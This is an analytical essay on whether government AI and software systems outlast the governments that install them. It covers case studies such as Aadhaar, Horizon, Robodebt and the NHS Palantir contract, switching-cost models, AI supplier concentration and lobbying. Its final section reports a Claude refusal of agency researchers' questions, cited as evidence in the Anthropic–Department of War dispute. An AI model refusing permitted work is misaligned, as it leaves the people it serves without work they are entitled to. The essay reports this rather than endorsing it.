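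In its first hundred days, the new government began to change the presidency, the Constitutional Court, the judiciary, the media and the laws that only a two-thirds majority can amend. D-Hub notes that some of these changes were controversial and asks how much freedom Tisza should have while it dismantles the old system. The surveillance equipment remained after the old government's defeat, and Magyar's ministers took over the ministries that had bought and operated it.

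### From a one-party state to a country with turnover

Protest is one of the few ways Chinese citizens can pressure officials. Where elections are competitive and the ballot is secret, people who are too frightened to protest can still vote without a camera recording their choice, so fewer protests need not mean more votes for the government. Surveillance could still influence an election before the vote, by discouraging candidates and donors or by revealing the opposition's plans to the ruling party. Neither study by Beraja and colleagues measures these effects.

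The Chinese results also depend on conditions that other countries may lack. Police there bought AI and cameras while hiring skilled staff over several years, under a party that expected to remain in office. A government with a four-year term has less time. It may also have no domestic industry to improve the software, so the innovation would still happen in China. But importing saves time, because a buyer can order a finished system that Chinese firms took years to develop.

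The international comparisons do not fill the gap either, because they group weak democracies with autocracies. Their results may come mainly from rulers who face no serious election. A better test for countries with frequent turnover would compare districts that received surveillance systems at different times and measure opposition activity and votes as well as protests.

A ruler who expects to lose office could also decide not to build such a system. If his chances of winning an election are about even, the people he spies on are about as likely as he is to control the system afterwards. This should make a cautious politician want legal limits on surveillance, just as the politicians Ginsburg describes want independent courts. But incumbents like those Popova describes may buy the system because they expect it to keep them in office. If they lose anyway, the next government could use it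 against them. Jutarnji list's *Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu* (2026) reports that Fidesz re-elected Orbán as its leader in June 2026, so he now leads the opposition to a government that controls the interior ministry's surveillance tools.

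## Do government computer systems outlast the governments that install them?

Hungary's new ministers have controlled the old government's surveillance tools for only about six months, so it is too early to say what they will do with them, but older systems have longer track records. Premise 4 of the lock-in argument is that AI systems in government are hard to undo. If this is true, and ordinary software is a good guide to AI, new governments that wanted to remove their predecessors' software should often have failed.

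But a system can also survive because the new government finds it useful, which is not lock-in in the narrower sense, so it matters whether anyone tried, or at least wanted, to remove it. Eight well-known cases show some of the possibilities. They were not randomly sampled, so they cannot show how often systems survive, and a system that a new minister quietly switched off would probably never have become well known. Most of the eight involve conventional software rather than modern AI.

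### Four systems that survived

India's Aadhaar scheme gives residents a twelve-digit number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. In 2009, a coalition led by the Congress party set up the authority that runs it. The main opposition party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), objected over security and cost, and in 2011 a parliamentary committee with a BJP chairman rejected a bill to give the scheme a legal basis. During the 2014 election campaign, the BJP's leader, Narendra Modi, called Aadhaar a political gimmick, and a senior colleague said the party would scrap it.

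Modi changed his mind about Aadhaar once he had won and could use it. He did not try to end it, and decided within about two months to keep it. Around 600 million people already had a number, and his government wanted to pay subsidies straight into bank accounts, which is easier if officials can check who each recipient is. Enrolment passed a billion in 2016, the year his government finally passed a law for the scheme. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare and tax but struck down a provision that let private companies use it.

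Ecuador's ECU-911 network combines an emergency call service with thousands of street cameras. President Rafael Correa's government launched it in 2012 with equipment from Chinese companies, including Huawei. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which Correa's opponents had long accused of following them.

Lenín Moreno, who became president in 2017, had been Correa's vice-president and ran as his chosen successor, so he had not promised to remove the network. He broke with Correa after the election and abolished the intelligence agency in 2018, but he set up a new one and kept the cameras. This resembles the partial repair that Peterson predicts for AI review. Two later presidents who opposed Correa's movement have also kept ECU-911. None of the three could simply close it, because it also sends out ambulances and fire engines.

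Mexico's army bought the spyware Pegasus in 2011. Three different parties held the presidency over the next seven years. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported attempts to infect the phones of Mexican journalists, lawyers and anti-corruption campaigners. Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office in December 2018 promising to end political spying, and he later said repeatedly that his government did not spy on anyone.

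In 2022 Mexican rights groups and Citizen Lab reported that Pegasus spyware had infected the phones of two journalists and a human-rights defender between 2019 and 2021. Leaked army documents also showed a 2019 contract with a company that sold the spyware. In 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Pegasus had infected the phone of Alejandro Encinas, President López Obrador's friend and undersecretary for human rights, who was investigating abuses by the army. The evidence against the army is circumstantial but strong. No public service depended on Pegasus, and López Obrador could have ordered the army to stop paying for it. But he relied on the generals, who stay when a president leaves, for policing and for building railways and airports.

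Horizon, the accounting system in Britain's post offices, began in 1996 under a Conservative government as part of a project to pay welfare benefits by card. The contractor was ICL, later part of Fujitsu. No party campaigned against the project. The Labour government that took office in 1997 cancelled the benefit card in 1999 because the project was in trouble, but let the Post Office install the accounting software in its branches.

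Faults in Horizon then made it look as if money was missing. Subpostmasters are the self-employed people who run most branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting, often based on Horizon's figures. The High Court ruled in 2019 that software errors could have caused the shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the convictions.

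Horizon itself stayed in use. The Post Office gave up on a replacement from IBM in the 2010s, and the one it began building itself in 2021 ran years late and far over budget. In 2025 the Post Office was still extending Fujitsu's contract. By then no minister had reason to defend Horizon, but more than 11,000 branches needed a system to record every sale and pension payment. Horizon is the clearest example of lock-in among the eight, having lasted about a decade since the first failed attempt to replace it.

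### Two systems that governments ended

Britain's Labour government passed a law for national identity cards in 2006. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats promised to scrap the scheme, and in 2007 the Conservatives warned likely contractors that they would cancel it. When the two parties formed a coalition in May 2010, British citizens had been able to get a card for about six months, and only about 15,000 people had one.

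Parliament repealed the law that December, and in February 2011 the government destroyed the hard drives that held the register. Ministers expected to save about £86 million over four years. Few people noticed the cards had gone, because banks and employers already accepted passports and driving licences. But the coalition kept the biometric permits that the same programme had introduced for foreign residents, and another Labour government announced a national digital identity scheme in September 2025.

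Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A conservative coalition government tested it in 2015 and introduced it nationally the next year. Software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. For example, a student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then have no income and properly claim benefits in the second half. The software would calculate her income as A$500 every fortnight and bill her for benefits she was entitled to.

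This method had no basis in law, as the government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019. The government stopped relying on averaged income and promised in May 2020 to repay about A$720 million. The same party was still in power, so turnover did not end Robodebt. But the Labor opposition promised a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, and set one up after winning the 2022 election. The commission reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that officials had received legal advice against the method before introducing it. Much of this might have stayed secret without a change of government.

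### American federal AI after January 2025

The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office. But Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation did not deal with what agencies had already done under the order. The detailed rules were in a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. OMB replaced that memorandum in April with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

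Under the new memorandum, agencies must still have a chief AI officer, publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and stop using high-risk AI if they cannot manage the risks properly. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compare the two versions and find the continuity more striking than the differences. Friedler helped write the Biden version and may be inclined to see its influence in the new one. They also record real changes. For example, the new list of uses that agencies should presume to be high-risk no longer includes election infrastructure or many systems used in education. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". A companion memorandum on buying AI changed more. Goodman (2025), in *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, says the new version "all but erases" its predecessor.

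The inventories of government AI use continued partly because Congress had required them. Trump ordered the first in the final weeks of his first term, Congress later wrote the requirement into law, and Biden's officials expanded it, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventories gave the public more information about government AI, which makes it easier for later governments to change course.

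The number of AI uses also grew under the new administration. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), OMB's latest inventory, published in April 2026, lists the 3,611 uses that Caputo cites, and 1,818 of them were in operation or on trial. The size of the increase is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a rise of 105 per cent from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) starts from a higher 2024 count and finds a rise of 69 per cent. NASA's count alone rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to report research projects. However, the inventory excludes the Department of Defense and intelligence agencies, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies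 report many standard commercial products in bulk.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses that appeared under the same agency and name in both years, or about half of the 2024 list. The rest may have ended or only changed names. Among the matched uses that agencies had classed as risky under Biden, 85 per cent kept a high-risk label under Trump. The other 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Agencies often justified removing the label by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, which is a narrower test than Biden's. Most deployed high-risk uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards, so agencies do not necessarily follow a rule just because it remains in force.

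The new administration also found its own uses for AI. FedScoop reports that an agency in the health department uses two AI tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. There is no sign that anyone had to overcome an inherited system to do this. According to Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government*, the administration did replace the US Digital Service, an office of technologists founded under President Obama, with the Department of Government Efficiency. The article argues that a different government could use AI for better ends, but only if voters elect leaders who act in the public interest, and agencies become more open about how they use AI and follow ethical rules backed by law and enforced by independent inspectors.

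### The NHS platform after July 2024

The Federated Data Platform connects data from hospitals and other parts of England's National Health Service (NHS) so staff can schedule operations and plan when patients go home. A group led by the American company Palantir supplies it. Palantir began this work during the pandemic, under a Conservative government. In December 2022 NHS England extended an earlier contract by six months for £11.5 million, twice the previous rate. According to Tech Monitor's *NHS agrees £11.5m Palantir contract extension as costs soar*, the official notice called a change of contractor "both impractical and uneconomic".

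NHS England awarded a group led by Palantir the contract for the permanent platform in November 2023. The contract was worth up to £330 million over seven years and began in March 2024, four months before Labour won power. Labour had not promised to cancel it.

NHS England's *Contract explainer* sets out the contract's several protections against dependence on one supplier. The contract commits the NHS to only three years. The NHS can export its data at any time and owns the products its staff build, although Palantir owns Foundry, the software they are built on. Labour could therefore leave the contract in March 2027.

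In June 2026, the House of Commons health committee recommended that ministers not extend Palantir's contract for the NHS data platform. Critics objected to Palantir's work for the Israeli military and American immigration enforcement, and doubted that the platform worked. The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* relays a report that 139 hospital trusts were connected to the platform in June but 52 of them used none of its applications. NHS England had claimed that the platform increased the number of operations, but later accepted that it could not separate the platform's effect from other causes, according to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*.

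On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir would keep its NHS contract until March 2029. He said that the NHS must not be "locked into any single technology" and that the search for a new contract would begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). A government review had found that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to a *Financial Times* article summarised in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026).

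The government was short of time partly because it had started late. If it takes 18 months to award a contract, ministers who wanted a new supplier by March 2027 had to begin by September 2025, more than a year after Labour took office. The new timetable also leaves little time. A search that begins in July 2027 would end in January 2029, two months before Palantir's contract ends, and one that begins in December would finish after the contract ends. The contract allows two more one-year extensions, and a general election is due by August 2029, so another government may make the final decision.

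Campaigners dispute that the government had no choice. europeanpowell's *One end date is not an exit*, a newsletter critical of Palantir, cites the legal campaign group Foxglove as saying the company must provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends. If so, ministers could have given notice in 2027 and still had two years to switch. The newsletter also says Britain's housing ministry replaced Palantir's software and reported saving millions of pounds. But The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* quotes another campaign group, the Good Law Project, calling the announcement "an incredible government climbdown".

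The government wants to keep the platform, whoever supplies it, so the platform's survival is not evidence of lock-in. Palantir's extra two years are better evidence, although they show only that the government stayed past one possible exit point, not that it was unable to leave.

### What separates the cases

| System and turnover | Age at turnover | What depended on it | Skills and contract | Court action | Use to the new government | Result |
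|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar, 2014 | 5 years | Some subsidies; about 600 million people had numbers | A state authority ran it | Limited its uses | High | Expanded |
| ECU-911, 2017 | 5 years | Emergency calls | State staff ran Chinese equipment | None decisive | High | Kept; intelligence agency replaced |
| Pegasus, 2018 | 7 years | No public service | The army operated licensed spyware | None decisive | High for the army | Use apparently continued |
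| Horizon, 2010 and 2024 | 10 and 24 years after installation | More than 11,000 branches | Fujitsu had most of the expertise | Exposed its faults in 2019 | Low, but branches needed it | Kept |
| UK identity cards, 2010 | 6 months for citizens | Almost nothing | Older documents still worked; contractors had warning | None decisive | None | Scrapped |
| Robodebt, 2022 | Already stopped | Expected budget savings | Staff could still check cases by hand | Decisive in 2019 | None | Refunds, then an inquiry |
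| US federal AI, 2025 | Varied | Varied | Contractors helped build most deployed uses with known origins | None decisive | High | Rules partly kept; uses grew |
| NHS platform, 2024 | 4 months | Some hospital planning | NHS staff build on Palantir's software; exit possible in 2027 | None decisive | Disputed | Palantir kept until 2029 |

The explanation that fits the results best is that new governments keep the systems they find useful. This is partly circular, because the main evidence that a government found a system useful is that it kept it. The comparison between Aadhaar and the British identity cards is more informative, because in both countries the opposition had attacked a national identity scheme that was only a few years old. Britain's new government saved money by cancelling a scheme that hardly anyone used, while India's hoped to save money by continuing one that already covered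 about half the population.

Whether a system outlasts the government that installed it depends less on its age than on how many services have come to depend on it. Pegasus was older than Aadhaar when power changed hands, but it would have been far easier to give up. The NHS contract was only four months old when Labour took office, and the new government let hospitals connect to the platform for two more years before it reviewed the supplier. Sania and colleagues' Amsterdam case fits this pattern, because the city ended its fraud-detection system before the welfare office relied on it.

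Courts can stop a practice faster than elections can, as Robodebt shows. Officials can comply with a ruling that a debt is unlawful by no longer collecting it, but a ruling against Horizon does not give post offices another way to record their sales. Similarly, the NHS had an exit clause but could not comfortably use it because nobody had prepared a replacement.

Both systems that governments ended were in countries with strong courts and legislatures, while the surveillance tools in Ecuador and Mexico survived. This fits the lock-in argument's prediction for weakly accountable societies. But presidents and generals in most countries like surveillance tools, so the type of system could explain the difference just as well.

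The cases give little support to the argument's conclusion that the outgoing government's interests stay entrenched. Aadhaar helped the BJP deliver its own welfare programmes, and ECU-911 passed to Correa's opponents. The cases fit better with the danger that a successor will use the systems it inherits. In Horizon and the NHS platform, the two cases closest to lock-in, the most obvious beneficiaries of continuity were the companies that supplied the software.

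### When nobody remembers the old way

Staff skills are harder to see than a contract, and a government may not notice that it has lost them until it tries to stop using the software. When software takes over a task, the agency stops training people to do it. Experienced staff move on and the written instructions go out of date. Suppose an office has 100 caseworkers who can assess claims by hand, and each year 15 per cent of those remaining leave and are not replaced. After one four-year term 52 are left, and after two terms 27. A government taking office then would need to train dozens of people before it could safely switch the software off.

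The staff who remain may also lose practice. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before they started using it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *Position* that the same loss of skill could leave whole countries unable to cope if an AI service failed or a foreign government cut it off, though they rely on scenarios rather than measurements.

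To remove a computer system, a government needs people who can do the work without it and people who understand the software well enough to replace it. Australia still had the first group when Robodebt collapsed. Officials had checked about 20,000 cases a year before the scheme and could go back to asking for payslips, although automation had raised the number to about 20,000 a week. The Post Office lacked the second group, because Fujitsu's engineers knew Horizon far better than its own staff did.

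In-house skill can make a system easier to run without making it much easier to leave. NHS England says its own staff build and maintain many of the platform's national products, which should help it judge other suppliers' offers. But if Palantir leaves, people who have learned to build applications in Foundry will have to learn another system and may have to rebuild much of what they made.

American agencies depend more on contractors. Brookings found that contractors had helped to build 72 per cent of the deployed AI uses whose origins agencies disclosed, although most entries in the full inventory gave no details. Biden's administration had planned to hire hundreds of AI specialists. Many of those it did hire were still on probation, and so easy to dismiss, when the new administration cut the workforce in early 2025. Nobody has published how many left. Between then and April 2026, the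 government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The president who takes office in January 2029 may inherit thousands of AI systems and few employees who know how to replace them.

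## Can a dominant AI supplier entrench its own interests?

A supplier has entrenched its own interests when it can raise prices, ignore complaints or shape the rules without losing the customer. Fujitsu and Palantir both won extensions of several British public contracts because no replacement was ready. The extensions brought them income, but do not show that either company planned them or could use its position to influence policy.

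### Low prices first, high prices later

The economist Paul Klemperer reviewed the theory of switching costs in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (1995). Customers will accept a higher price if leaving would be expensive. Suppliers therefore compete hard for new customers, sometimes selling at a loss, and raise the price once those customers depend on them.

Suppose a tax agency uses one company's AI software, and a rival would do the same work for 2 million less a year. Switching would save the agency 10 million over five years, but converting its records, retraining its staff and running both systems for a while would cost 12 million. The agency is better off staying, so its supplier can keep the contract while charging more than the rival. The difference could reach 2.4 million a year, at which point five years of savings would equal the cost of switching.

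If several companies expect to earn up to 12 million extra in this way, they will compete for the original contract by cutting their opening price, perhaps by nearly as much. For a customer who stays throughout, this discount offsets much of the later overcharge. A government may not benefit in the same way, because the cabinet that signs the contract gets the discount and later cabinets pay the overcharge. Debt has a similar effect in Alesina and Tabellini's model, where it lets one party spend money that another has to repay.

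In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offered their AI assistants to American federal agencies at an introductory price of a dollar or less. These offers fit the first half of a pattern in which low prices are followed by high ones. But companies also discount new products to advertise them, and it is too early to tell whether these suppliers will charge high prices later.

Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro found a limit to this advantage in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (1988). In their model, each supplier charges all its customers the same price. A supplier with many dependent customers would rather keep its price high than cut it to attract new customers, so the new customers go to its rival. Switching costs can therefore trap individual customers without giving one company the whole market. This limit is weaker where suppliers negotiate each contract separately,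 as they often do with governments, because they can then overcharge existing customers while undercutting rivals for new ones.

### Why governments with short horizons stay

The calculation also depends on how far ahead the customer looks. In this table the rival is always 2 million a year cheaper, and the amounts are in millions.

| Cost of switching | Years the customer considers | Savings | Switches? | Largest yearly overcharge it would accept |
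|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 10 | No | 2.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | Yes | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | No | 3.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 20 | Yes | 0.6 |

A minister who faces an election in two years and cares only about results before then will accept an overcharge five times as large as a customer who looks ten years ahead would.

A new government should have more reason to switch suppliers because it has a full term to recover the cost. If switching costs 6 million and saves 2 million a year, a government with four years in office would save 8 million by switching immediately. But if it needs 18 months to choose a replacement, as the NHS expects to, it would save only 5 million before the next election. That is less than the cost of switching, so it has no financial reason to do so. Frequent turnover can therefore keep a supplier in place through successive governments, even if none of them likes the contract.

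A rival supplier can break this pattern by paying for the move, or a finance ministry can spread the cost over many years. If the agency paid the 6 million in ten equal annual instalments, even a minister with two years left would save 1.4 million a year. Governments that can borrow therefore have less reason to stay with their supplier than the table suggests.

### When the customer stops checking

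A customer who cannot leave also has less reason to monitor what it has bought. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model this with a supplier, a customer and a regulator:

1. The supplier decides how open its system will be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm.
2. The customer adopts the system if it is open enough to meet a fixed purchasing standard, then decides how closely to monitor it.
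3. The system may cause harm, for example by wrongly stopping someone's pension. If there is evidence, the regulator can penalise the supplier and the customer can recover part of its loss.

The model uses two simple formulas:

Chance of harm = *θ* − *e*

Chance of evidence = 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*)

Here *θ* is the risk before the supplier does anything, *e* is its effort to prevent harm, *t* is openness to inspection and *m* is the customer's monitoring. The second formula leaves out two constants that Burnat and Davidson set to 1 in their example.

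Switching costs reduce what a customer can gain from evidence of harm. In the example, a customer with evidence recovers 1/(1 + *s*) of its loss, where *s* is the switching cost. It recovers half when *s* is 1, because it can credibly threaten to leave, but only a tenth when *s* is 9, so monitoring is hardly worth the money. With less monitoring, there is less evidence, so the supplier expects fewer penalties and spends less on preventing harm.

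Burnat and Davidson set *θ* at 0.6 and the purchasing standard at 0.2, and get these results:

| Situation | *s* | Monitoring | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost | 9 | 0.03 | 37% |
| Lower switching cost | 1 | 0.10 | 27% |
| Lower switching cost and a strong independent audit | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In all three cases the supplier makes its system only as open as the purchasing standard requires. Burnat and Davidson call the first two cases proxy compliance, because the supplier meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. An official who looked only at the paperwork could not tell whether a system was closely monitored or neglected.

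Lower switching costs contribute less to the last result than the table suggests. In this example, an audit less than half as strong would reduce the chance of harm to zero at any switching cost. Changing switching costs alone has a more modest effect, since the same formulas give a 21 per cent chance of harm if leaving is free and 42 per cent if it is impossible.

They matter even less where accountability is weak. If the penalty is a fifth as large, cutting *s* from 9 to 1 lowers the chance of harm only from 55 to 52 per cent. A ministry that can leave its supplier may monitor the system more closely, but this barely changes the supplier's behaviour if the regulator rarely punishes anyone.

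Burnat and Davidson did not base their numbers on data. Their model also covers only one supplier and one period, so it leaves out competition and cannot show whether dependence grows over time. Dependence plausibly would grow, because staff who stop checking a system also lose the skills to replace it.

### Chips, cloud, models and public contracts

Market power differs between the layers of an AI service. The model runs on specialised chips, usually in data centres that a cloud company rents out, and a government often buys a finished product built on the model and this infrastructure.

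Chips are the most concentrated layer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Google's and Amazon's own chips supplied much of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips for all three companies, so manufacturing is more concentrated than design.

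A few companies also dominate cloud computing. In 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending on cloud services, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider each year. So little switching suggests that leaving is hard, though some customers presumably stayed because they were satisfied.

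Competition is much stronger among models. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. The leading company may have changed less often, because some of these changes may have been a company overtaking its own earlier model. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by months rather than years. A model company that overcharges therefore risks losing customers to an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

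One company may be far ahead in public contracts even when many firms make good models. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) cites a tracker of AI contracts in the British public sector, consulted in November 2025. Microsoft had won more than £1 billion of contracts since 2018, nearly three times as much as second-placed Palantir and far more than all other suppliers combined. But contract values do not measure how hard each system would be to replace.

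### How rivalry and concentration coexist

The supply of computing capacity stays concentrated even when AI laboratories compete, because they buy or rent it from the same few companies. Customers may change models when one laboratory overtakes another, but both laboratories still need chips. Intense competition can even strengthen the chip makers by increasing demand.

The layers of the AI supply chain also change at different speeds. A laboratory can catch up in months if it has enough computing capacity, because researchers change jobs and useful methods spread. A new factory for advanced chips takes years to build and costs tens of billions of dollars.

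A government can replace a model fairly easily if it only sends the model text and receives text in return. Replacement is harder if staff have adapted the model to their own records or built tools that work only with one company's product. The records, access permissions and staff routines are usually tied to the cloud service or platform around the model, so a ministry could change models every year and still depend on the same platform company.

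A platform company may benefit from being able to offer whichever model is best while remaining the only company that knows how the parts of the system fit together. It can also affect citizens more directly than a chip maker can, because its software may determine which records an official sees. However, a chip maker or cloud company can decide whom to supply first when capacity is short, which gives it influence over many governments and model companies at once.

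### Money and elections

A supplier can use its profits to protect its market position by lobbying for favourable rules or helping friendly candidates win. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. People linked to AI companies gave far more to political campaigns in the 2026 American elections. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans.

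Two rival groups spent heavily on congressional candidates. The totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Andreessen, Brockman and other technology investors | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
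| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is poor evidence of influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Individual contests are more informative, and their results are mixed. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. Miller and colleagues report that a group closely linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into a Republican senator's campaign in South Carolina. The senator lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

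National politics probably mattered more than AI money. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. In an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A candidate might reasonably fear these voters more than an advertising campaign.

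Milanovic and colleagues expect turnover to discourage firms from buying influence, but Leading the Future reduced its risk from turnover by supporting both parties. It used separate committees, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. It also spent $27.4 million on primaries, where advertising can make a little-known candidate familiar before most voters are paying attention. An industry with companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford these sums even if many of the candidates lose.

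But funding a politician's campaign does not guarantee their support later. The same group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida and then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Brockman also dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

A supplier that wants to keep its position may only need to block new laws. An American bill has to pass both chambers of Congress, usually with 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. Opponents can stop it at any of these points. A supplier whose political spending fails to elect a friendly majority may therefore still gain enough access to weaken or delay a bill.

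Rivalry among AI companies offers some protection, because they disagree about regulation and will pay to defeat each other's candidates. It offers less where their interests coincide. Both sides promote AI, and every supplier gains if governments buy more of it, so neither side is likely to pay for a campaign against government dependence on AI in general.

### Expertise that only the supplier has

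A supplier can also influence policy because officials need its help to understand what they have bought. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in British public-sector AI, many of them in local government. One said there were very few specialist suppliers, and that these suppliers want to add their own AI to products councils already use and charge extra for it. Another said councils were to some extent "at the mercy of vendors" when asking for changes.

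Only 2 per cent of the local public-sector workforce has a background in digital technology or data, compared with 6 per cent across the British public sector. A council with few experts may have to ask its supplier, which has a stake in each answer, whether a proposed safeguard is feasible, how much it would cost and whether a rival's product could replace the current one.

These interviews show what some officials experience, but not how common those experiences are. They also include encouraging examples. Some councils have built their own tools for children's services, and one interviewee said that authorities working with universities were making faster progress.

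### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In 2026 a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested how much leverage a leading supplier has over a powerful customer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

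Anthropic's contractual terms for the department banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not directly see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The department's spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely about who would decide how to use the model.

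On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" and gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The judge later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic endangered national security, while the second implied the company was essential to it.

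Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth issued designations under two laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the first law. The court accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but not that it could impose such broad penalties.

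On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the second covers risks from "any person". The majority held that a supplier could be a risk under the second law without intending harm. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

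According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Department of War feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The California court had considered an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve it. The dissenting appeals judge thought that the second law also required malicious intent.

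Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Department of War can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

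### Who had more leverage?

At first the department depended on Claude more than its threats suggested. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), drawing on CNBC's reporting, says the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. The California court found that the department kept pursuing a contract immediately after the ban, telling Anthropic that "we are very close here". By August the government was also discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

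But the department could leave Anthropic if it had a few months. Its deadline for ending all work involving Anthropic was 30 September, seven months after Trump's order. On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that it was not using Claude for "war activities". His statement didn't rule out other uses, and he had an interest in making Anthropic look dispensable. If his statement is accurate, one of the world's largest customers replaced a leading model in its military work within nine months. By contrast, the Post Office has been trying to replace Horizon for about a decade.

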